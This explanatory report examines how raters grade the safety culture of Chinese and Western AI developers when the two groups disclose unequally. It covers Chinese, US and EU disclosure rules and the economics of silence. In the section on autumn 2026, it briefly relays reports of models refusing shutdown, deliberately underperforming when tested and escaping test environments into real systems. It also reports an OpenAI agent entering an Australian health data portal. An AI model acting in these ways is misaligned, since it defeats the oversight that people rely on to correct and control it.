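# Comparing the safety culture of Chinese and Western AI developers when they disclose unequally

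## What a safety rating measures, and why silence is a problem

Several outside organisations score how seriously AI developers take safety. Developers here are the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge. The raters seldom see inside these companies, so they work mostly from what the companies publish. Chinese and Western developers publish under different laws, in different languages and for different readers, which makes a low score for a Chinese developer hard to interpret.

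The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, contains safety grades for nine developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and a panel of seven experts gave the grades, largely on the basis of public documents. DeepSeek got an F, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D-. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ or a C. Anthropic scored 2.66 and DeepSeek 0.47 on the underlying scale, where an A counts as 4.0. The grades do not divide cleanly by country, however. Meta got a D+, and the American developer xAI and the French developer Mistral both failed. Mistral had the lowest score of all (0.33).

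Companies control what they disclose, and the institute concedes that this makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". So DeepSeek's F may reflect how it treats safety, or only how much it publishes.

### Safety culture, practice and disclosure

The idea of a safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the phrase in its report on the causes of the April 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, but left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and in the people who work there, which ensures that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* describes it more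 plainly, focusing on a collective commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals".

That wording carries over well to AI. Safety culture here means the shared values, habits and incentives that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims, such as meeting a launch date, matching a rival's new model or securing the next round of investment. Culture therefore shows mainly under pressure, so a developer whose safety staff have never asked for an expensive delay has had little occasion to show it.

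A safety practice is something a developer does for safety, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, whether or not outsiders can see it. Disclosure is what a developer makes known about its practices, either to everyone (public disclosure) or only to an authority (regulatory disclosure). Culture, practice and disclosure are often correlated, so raters can use one as a rough guide to another, but they don't always match.

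Chernobyl provides an example of practice without culture. Before the fatal test, the staff switched off the reactor's emergency core cooling system. The test schedule required this, and the chief engineer had approved it, as the regulations demanded. The staff then left the system off for far longer than they needed to, with the reactor running at half power. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concluded that this probably did not affect the accident but still showed a poor safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 paper on what AI can learn from disasters in other fields, makes the general point that culture affects which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate, but does not carry out those actions. It warns against treating culture as a component that a company can install.

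DeepSeek may have done safety work that it did not disclose. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that the company quietly evaluated its models for severe risks and did not publish the results. Nobody outside the company knows the scope or timing of that work. If the story is right, a rater who reads only public documents would give DeepSeek the same mark as a developer that had run no such evaluation.

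Meta's disclosure is better than its culture. Its whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well as a document, but the Future of Life Institute found that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to speak up will probably give the enforcement more weight than the policy.

Raters treat the three as one anyway, often because documents are all they have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers name the severe risks they test for and say what they will do when a threshold is reached. One company scored 75% on the item for strong risk culture because its framework mentions building risk-aware practices into its staff's daily work. That sentence is disclosure, and it may describe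 a real practice, but a reader of the framework can't tell whether the company's engineers would delay a release over a bad test result.

The nuclear advisory group warned in its IAEA report that any organisation shown a description of a good safety culture will answer, "But this is what we do already". The group therefore attached a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves, and asked readers not to use it as a yes/no checklist. It still thought assessment was possible, because attitudes are intangible but leave tangible signs from which an assessor can infer them. Raters of AI developers assume the same, but the developers choose most of the signs that raters see.

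Selective disclosure misled even the IAEA advisory group that coined the term "safety culture". At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident on an improbable series of rule violations by the operators. The group found this plausible and did not look for other explanations. It did not know about a flaw in the control rods, most of which carried a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core, and the reaction there briefly sped up instead of slowing. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at the Ignalina plant in 1983, but the account given in Vienna left it out. In 1992 the group wrote that its first report would have been different had it known. It also found that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For instance, it had been led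 to believe that running the reactor below 700 megawatts was banned, but there had been no such ban.

After seeing the fuller record, the group shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. It still found that the operators had a weak safety culture, and it now said the same of the designers and regulators across the Soviet nuclear industry.

### The developers

Six Chinese developers matter most for the comparison. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described DeepSeek's V4 as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models through its cloud computing arm. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is a start-up backed by Alibaba (Carnegie Endowment,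 2025). MiniMax, in Shanghai, builds language and video models and runs a companion app. ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot. The only Chinese companies the Index grades are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

On the Western side, Anthropic makes Claude, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now builds the Muse Spark model family. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) uses xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI. Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer.

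### Three readings of a low score

The simplest reading of DeepSeek's F is that its safety culture is weak and it discloses little because it has done little safety work. Publishing a safety framework costs very little next to training a model, and a developer that had done the work would usually gain by showing it. Yet when the panel graded DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, none of the three had published one. It is hard to attribute all of this to Chinese law or language, since Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and the other two did not. A developer that leaves the gravest risks entirely to government guidance has chosen what the institute, describing all three companies, calls "complete passivity".

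A developer may also have safety practices that the rater cannot see. A Chinese developer can have sound commercial reasons to keep quiet. Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun, director of a Singapore nonprofit called the AI Governance Exchange, who says American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. In China, they write, a model with a reputation for risk has trouble winning acceptance from regulators and investors. If that is right, an American developer would publish an evaluation that a Chinese developer with the same result would keep internal, and the rater would record this difference in incentives as a difference in safety.

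The remaining possibility is that the developer answers to the state, while the rater assumes it should answer to the public. Under China's filing procedure, a provider submits its service and a security assessment to the authorities before public launch, and the authorities can take the service off the market. American developers have relied more on voluntary promises to the public, which they can take back. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. The institute says it is not obvious whether developers are more likely to keep their own voluntary commitments or to follow draft laws and government standards that are not yet in force. On this reading, a Chinese developer reports to a body that can punish it, but gets no credit for doing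 so in a rating built on public promises.

How far this excuses a low score depends on two things. The first is whether the authority asks about the severe risks and enforces its requirements. In the nuclear industry, the IAEA placed the foundation of safety culture in national law, so answering to the state is not a defect in itself. But Soviet nuclear regulations contained many of the right requirements that nobody enforced, and the regulator was not independent.

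Another question is whether safety work required by the government counts as culture. The Index's panel seems to give it less credit. The Index says that the rating of each of the three Chinese companies "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". One reason for giving it less credit is that culture is supposed to cover situations that no rule foresaw. But some American developers may also test their models because a state law requires it, and a fair rater would have to treat that work the same way.

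An inspector with a month of unrestricted access to DeepSeek could look for evidence of three possibilities. If the safety culture is weak, the inspector would find few tests for severe risks and nobody with the authority to delay a release. If DeepSeek has undisclosed safety practices, there would be test reports, and perhaps a launch or two that changed because of them. If its safety work mainly serves the authorities, the inspector would find a busy compliance team and extensive files organised around the authorities' list of dangers, which may or may not match the rater's. More than one of these can be true of the same company, and the answer for DeepSeek may not hold for Alibaba or Z.ai.

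xAI and Mistral were the two Western developers that failed. xAI failed even though it had published a safety framework, so developers can get an F for reasons other than silence. Mistral had not published one, and Chinese regulation can't explain its score.

### What a rater can look at

In nuclear power the inspector is real. To assess safety culture, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes, the IAEA visits facilities and reviews documents and procedures on the spot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something similar for AI developers. Its auditors would go beyond checking that policies exist, and ask whether the organisation hunts for hidden faults before they cause an incident. The paper borrows a ladder from safety engineering, which runs from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial, through reactive and bureaucratic ones, up to "generative" cultures that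 look for trouble as a matter of routine. So far this is mostly a proposal. Safety audits of whole organisations are not common in AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A rater therefore has to make do with other evidence, and each kind sits at a different distance from culture:

- Legal duties show what a developer must disclose, and to whom. They help a rater tell a company that is withholding something from one that nobody has asked.
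- Expert grades, like those in the Index, combine many kinds of evidence through human judgement. They reach further than a checklist, and they depend on what the experts had in front of them.
- Transparency checklists count disclosures. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, an item that DeepSeek has not disclosed scores 0. That is the correct score for transparency, and it becomes misleading only when a reader takes it as a score for safety.
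- Companies' answers to questionnaires can bring out practices that appear in no public document. The rater usually has to take them on trust.
- Tests of released models do not depend on the developer's candour. CAISI ran its own evaluations of DeepSeek V4, some of them on benchmarks that are not public. When a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, outsiders can test it without the developer's help. A test of this sort examines the product, though, and a safe product can come out of a careless company, or the reverse.
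- Testimony from staff, leaks and Chinese-language records come closest to culture, since they can show what happened when safety got in the way of something else. They are also the patchiest evidence, because they exist only where someone was willing to talk or thought to write things down.

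## What each developer must disclose, and to whom

Suppose a company in Hangzhou and a company in San Francisco each want to launch a new model as a public chatbot, and the two models have about the same abilities. Both companies write a lot of documentation before launch. The Chinese company sends most of it to a government office, and the public sees little more than a name and a number. The American company publishes much of it on its website, partly because California now requires this. The documents also cover different dangers, which matters more for a safety rating than who receives them.

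### A launch in China

The Hangzhou company has to disclose very little to the authorities during training. China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, brought into force in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use. A company could therefore run a very capable model in-house for months without filing anything, even though someone could steal the model or the developer could lose control of it during that time.

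The duties start when the company prepares a public service. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 17 of the Interim Measures covers any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes a general chatbot. Before launch, the provider must register the service and pass a security assessment, which requires showing that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

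GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025, sets out the details of the assessment. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it specifies what the binding rules leave vague. It lists 31 risks under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability, and covers training data, testing and monitoring after launch. Its forerunner, the February 2024 technical document TC260-003, illustrates the method. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and puts a sample of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

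The company then makes two filings. The generative AI filing comes first and requires more material. The company sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment report, user agreement, rules for annotating training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office reviews the package and passes it on to Beijing. The second is the algorithm filing, which comes from older rules on recommendation systems. The company must give the CAC a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch.

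Almost none of this becomes public. The CAC publishes lists of the services that have cleared the process, with each company's name and the date, and each app has to display its filing number. A rater abroad can confirm that a chatbot cleared the process, but can't see how it did on the test questions or whether the regulator asked for changes.

Content labelling is easier to check, because anyone with a copy of a file can look for the labels. Since September 2025, Chinese law has required providers to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The AI Safety Index includes watermarking among its 37 indicators, so this requirement should help a Chinese developer's score.

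Incident reports go to the authorities. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, fix the model and report the matter. Since November 2025, separate CAC rules have given most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Zhang and colleagues describe the September 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI services as China's first attempt at a response playbook for the technology. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They carry no penalty of their own.

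Penalties under the Interim Measures range from a warning to suspension of the service. Since January 2026, the revised Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst breaches of network security. Suspension is probably the bigger threat to a company whose main product is a chatbot.

None of these duties clearly covers the risks that outside raters weigh most heavily: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale hacking, and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute likewise told its graders that no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks. This weakens the defence that a Chinese developer answers to the state instead of the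 public, because the published rules make it answer mostly for other things. DeepSeek's filing could be detailed and accurate and still contain nothing on whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. Officials may ask about that privately, and state-linked institutes run some tests of their own.

### What changed in autumn 2026

Three developments in September and October 2026 might have closed this gap: a new government framework, a new round of draft AI laws, and export controls.

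*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out in mid-September 2026. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the CAC's guidance. Earlier versions already listed weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among the risks. The new version adds a warning in its preface that AI systems have begun to speed up their own improvement, and its principles now include work towards agreed guidelines on catastrophic risk. It also describes reports of models refusing to shut down, deliberately doing worse when they detected a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems.

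The framework also criticises closed models because outsiders find their safety mechanisms hard to audit, which is much the same complaint Western raters make about Chinese companies. It is just as critical of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy.

A developer that ignores the framework's passages on catastrophic risk currently breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. The framework could become binding over time. Version 2.0 had called for a national system of AI safety assessment, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, and TC260 has based its plans for technical standards on the framework.

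The draft AI laws have even less force, because scholars wrote them. A Zhejiang University draft that appeared in October protects users' rights and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to Caixin's report on the draft (2026). If legislators acted on those complaints, the regulator might see less before a launch than it does today. An earlier expert draft added protection for whistleblowers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. Such protection would help outside raters more than most of the existing rules do, because staff are often the only people who know what a company did with a bad test result.

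A single AI law may be some way off. AI Safety in China reported that Zhang Linghan, the lead author of another expert draft, has argued that China is turning to a more integrated approach, which could mean writing AI provisions into existing laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law, with its new clause on AI, fits that approach.

The export controls do bind companies. The commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (2026), issued with the science ministry on 16 October, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Public comments closed on 15 November, but companies had to start registering at once and must continue until the final list takes effect. A company has to register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes to a foreign owner. It must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for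 what purpose and at what price. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered, according to a state-media account that ChinaTechNews relayed in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

The ministry's draft list would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. So China now has a binding national measure that addresses a frontier risk by name, and the institute's July statement needs that qualification. But the measure only controls exports. It doesn't require a developer to test a model for hacking ability before releasing it to Chinese users, and the main items on the registration form are unrelated to safety testing.

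### A launch in the United States

The San Francisco company's duties come mainly from California law. The state's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Zhang and colleagues write that the framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities and what precautions it will take when a model crosses a threshold. The risks include cyberattacks, models that evade their developer's control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

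When the company launches the model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of those risks and describes how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The public does not see these summaries, and the Chinese rules have no equivalent. The company must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

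SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a Californian framework is now better evidence of practice than a voluntary one was in 2024. But it is weaker evidence of culture, because the company may simply be obeying the law. One decent reason to still give the framework more credit than a Chinese security assessment is that only the framework covers the severe risks. The public version may have gaps, since SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security.

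New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that fines for a first violation reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until then, no state law requires an outsider to check whether a company follows its framework.

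The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary White House accord promising proper internal controls for frontier models, according to Xinhua's review of AI in September 2026. Anthropic has privately pitched a bill to members of Congress. According to Ifeng's report on the bill (2026), which relays a Politico story, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test frontier models regularly, and report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an evaluation. The most important test results would go to a government office first, somewhat as they do in China.

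The incident rules also allow long delays, so a rater can't assume that American law will bring an incident to light quickly. An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's national health insurance system in June 2026, and the Australian government said it heard from OpenAI only in September, according to Xinhua. SB 53 probably didn't apply, since most of its categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe.

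### A launch in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and must assess and reduce the model's severe risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

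Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Zhang and colleagues describe its main requirements. A signatory must write a framework that divides risk into tiers according to what its models can do, with at least one tier beyond the abilities of current models. It must estimate when its models might reach that tier. It must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

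Most of this paperwork goes to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Code, developers need to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral signed the Code, so if its models are above the threshold, it may well have given the AI Office a framework that the Index's graders never saw. People offer the same excuse for DeepSeek, but it is somewhat stronger for Mistral because the European regulator does ask about severe risks.

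A Chinese developer with a large enough model on the European market must also give the EU an assessment of exactly the risks that the filing China requires leaves out. American state laws don't exempt foreign companies either, though it is unclear whether California could collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Chinese and Western developers have also made promises that go beyond the law. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai was the only Chinese signatory. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

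Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that the Chinese and Seoul texts both promise, sometimes in identical words, to test models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for security. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese text has more on data security and infrastructure, and a line on open-source releases. The Seoul text is mainly about red lines, which are levels of risk that a company promises not to cross, and what the company will do if a model gets near one. Singer suggests that the Chinese side avoided red lines because Beijing did not want to appear to overregulate AI while relying on it for growth.

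The promises also go to different audiences. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry, organised the Chinese pledge. Singer points out that an earlier pledge from the alliance contributed to later regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signs is therefore partly telling a ministry that it will cooperate with future rules. The updated Chinese pledge of July 2025 asked signatories to examine misuse in "frontier fields" more closely, and Zhang and colleagues count five new companies among its signatories.

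The evidence on who has kept these promises is thin but supports some conclusions. The easiest promise to check is the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one. Two other signatories, Z.ai of China and Mistral of France, still had not when the Index's panel graded them in 2026. Z.ai's failure is hard to blame on Chinese custom, since the company had publicly promised to publish.

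The Seoul text also contains a harder promise, not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep its risks below the thresholds. The leading Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, kept the easier promise to publish, but all four have retreated from their pledges to pause.

DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese text, which sets no date for publishing a framework, so they have not missed a deadline by not publishing one. They did promise to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. If DeepSeek has run undisclosed risk evaluations, as reported, it has kept at least some of that promise, but outsiders cannot verify this.

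### What a company may tell a foreigner

Chinese law does keep some information from foreign raters, most obviously state secrets. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds two further classes, "important data" and the more sensitive "core data", which a company can't freely send abroad. Rules on software flaws, also from 2021, forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to a foreigner other than the maker of the product. If DeepSeek measured its model's hacking ability by having it search real software for unknown flaws, the company could not give details of those flaws to a rater in California, but the rule would not stop it from reporting how many the model found.

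The Counter-Espionage Law is vaguer and probably discourages more disclosure. Since its revision in 2023, it has covered state secrets as well as documents and data "related to national security and interests", but it doesn't list what falls into that second category. A company lawyer therefore can't be certain that the law doesn't cover a detailed account of testing a model for bioweapons risks. Caution about disclosure has also grown. Chinese officials discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak proprietary model technology, according to RANE's note on potential export restrictions (2026), which cites a Reuters report from July.

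The new export controls mostly leave disclosure alone. They don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. They also exclude access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so foreigners can still test Chinese chatbots remotely. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised nearly automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology and for joint research with overseas resources, according to CCTV News's transcript of questions and answers on the catalogue (2026). Concordia AI described the controls in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

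The draft would ban the export of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Giving a foreign tester a copy of an unreleased model might also trigger the registration duty, since that could count as licensing technology for use abroad. A written answer to a questionnaire fits none of the listed triggers because it is not a sale, a licence or a change of ownership, though the ministry can add other triggers by notice.

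No published Chinese rule forbids a company to publish a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy, the name of the executive who can stop a launch, or a summary of its test results. Several Chinese organisations have published such material. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a full framework in July 2025, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Alibaba published a report on its alignment work, red teaming and content screening, according to AI Safety in China. Companies that list on a stock exchange also describe their risks in a prospectus. The law is therefore a poor explanation for DeepSeek not publishing a framework, but a fairly good one when it declines to send a foreigner the details of a dangerous-capability test.

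Companies simply choose not to make many of the disclosures that fall between these two cases. Answering a foreign questionnaire offers a Chinese developer little commercial benefit and carries a small risk of serious trouble, so a cautious lawyer would leave it unanswered. American policy gives Chinese developers another reason not to answer, since export controls and entity listings have become a leading grievance, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. An entity listing puts a company on a US government list that restricts what others may supply to it, such as chips or unpublished technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, but it still answered the Index's survey. Distrust may therefore explain some of the silence at DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it doesn't make silence unavoidable.

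A Chinese rater would also face obstacles in assessing Western developers. RANE reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Fable 5 had been public for only days, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. While the order lasted, a tester in Beijing could read Anthropic's safety documents but could not check them against the model. A tester in California can download DeepSeek's open-weight models but has little to read about how the company handles severe risks.

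### Who can see what

The table shows what information each audience receives under the rules in force or about to take effect. "Public" means people in the developer's home country. A foreign rater sees the same information as the public unless the table notes a difference.

| Information | Regulator | Public | Foreign rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Security assessment and test questions | CAC, provincial and national | Service name, company, date and filing number | Same as the public |
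| Tests for severe risks | No explicit duty to submit them | Only what the company publishes | Same, plus any survey answers; some details legally risky to share |
| Content labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious incidents | Yes, within hours for major cybersecurity incidents | No general duty to publish | No |
| Export registration | Commerce ministry | No | No |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
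| **United States** | | | |
| Safety framework and launch report | Yes | Yes, with redactions (California; New York requires frameworks from 2027) | Same as the public |
| Risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| Serious incidents | California within 15 days or 24 hours; New York within 72 hours from 2027 | No general duty to publish each report | No |
| Access to closed models | Depends on agreements with the developer | Yes, once released | Usually, but export orders can block it |
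| **European Union** | | | |
| Framework and risk assessment | The Commission's AI Office | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Same as the public |
| Serious incidents | AI Office, from two days under the Code | No general duty to publish | No |

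## When silence is evidence of weak safety

Around 1980, economists studied a problem much like the rater's, in which a seller knows how good a product is, the buyer doesn't, and the seller decides how much to reveal. They found that under certain conditions silence doesn't help the seller, because a sensible buyer assumes the worst. If those conditions held for AI developers, DeepSeek's silence about severe risks would be strong evidence of weak safety.

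### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples as an example. Each box can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many it contains. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but may not lie. Suppose the seller writes "at least six apples" on the label. The buyer can work out that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty. The seller can't do better than to state the true number. This holds even for a monopolist selling to first-time buyers.

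Economists call the process unravelling, because the best sellers leave the silent group first. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes by Smith, illustrates this with students' grades. Grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. At first, only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The rest average 2.9, so an employer assumes 2.9 for anyone who stays silent. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 now gains by disclosing. Once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45, and those just above that gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the students with the lowest grades have nothing to gain.

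Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. This milder conclusion probably fits a rater with limited time better. If a developer has room to report only five of twenty test results, the other fifteen may be mediocre without being terrible.

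The full argument needs several conditions:

- Disclosure is cheap and the audience can check it. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.
- The audience knows that the seller has the information. Milgrom's proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- The seller cares what this particular audience thinks. In the models it has to, because the audience decides what to pay or how much to buy.

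When quality is too costly to prove, Grossman suggests that the seller can instead give a full warranty against a failure that everyone would notice, such as a car breaking down. The buyer then no longer needs to know the quality. But no AI developer could credibly promise to compensate the victims of a pandemic, so warranties do little for severe risks.

### How the argument fails

In practice, sellers often don't disclose the quality of their products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists the reasons for this among the field's key theoretical questions.

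One reason is that disclosure can be a burden. Suppose that disclosing a grade is as bad for a student as losing 0.3 grade points. The formula in Smith's notes implies that students below 2.6 then stay silent, and their average is 2.3. A student with 2.5 is well above the bottom but does better by staying silent, because disclosing would leave them with the equivalent of 2.2 instead of 2.3. If the burden reaches a full grade point, nobody discloses and silence carries no information.

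Dye asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that some managers have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. According to the summary of this result in *Certification Design with Common Values*, low-quality sellers can then hide among the uninformed ones.

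Suppose one student in five has no grades yet, and an employer can't tell these students from the ones who are hiding something. Students with grades below about 2.62 then stay silent, and the employer's best estimate for a silent student is also about 2.62. If half the students have no grades yet, both figures rise to about 2.83. The estimate never reaches the overall average of 3.0, so silence still counts against a student in Dye's model, but much less than in Grossman's.

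Dye's excuse, that a silent company may not have the information, works better for some facts about an AI developer than for others. A company that has never tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen has no result to publish, but not running that test is itself a gap in its safety practices. The excuse hardly applies to a developer's own procedures, since every company knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy.

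According to Smith's notes, the same model also covers managers who don't care about the price and managers who have information but can't convey it credibly. Both explanations fit Chinese developers better than ignorance does.

### A laboratory test

The theory also assumes that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed. The experimenters also asked players what they believed, so they could compare those beliefs with the players' choices.

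Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

Raters of AI developers rarely find out what a silent company was doing, so they get very little feedback on their grades. This suggests that a rater who gives silent developers the benefit of the doubt may be too generous, and may also encourage more silence. But leniency doesn't explain much of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's silence, because they already get very low grades in the AI Safety Index. Either they have little to show, or disclosure would hurt them more than a better grade would help them.

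### How much silence should lower a rater's estimate

How much a developer's silence tells a rater depends mostly on how often developers that have a safety practice disclose it. Suppose 50 of 100 developers test their models for help with biological weapons, and 90% of those 50 publish the fact. The other 50 don't test and never claim to. Only 5 of the 55 silent developers, or about 9%, test their models, so a rater who assumes that a silent developer doesn't test will usually be right.

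Now suppose that only 20% of the developers that test say so. Ten publish and 40 stay silent, so the probability that a silent developer tests is 40/90, or about 44%. That is only slightly below the 50% the rater would have estimated before looking at any documents.

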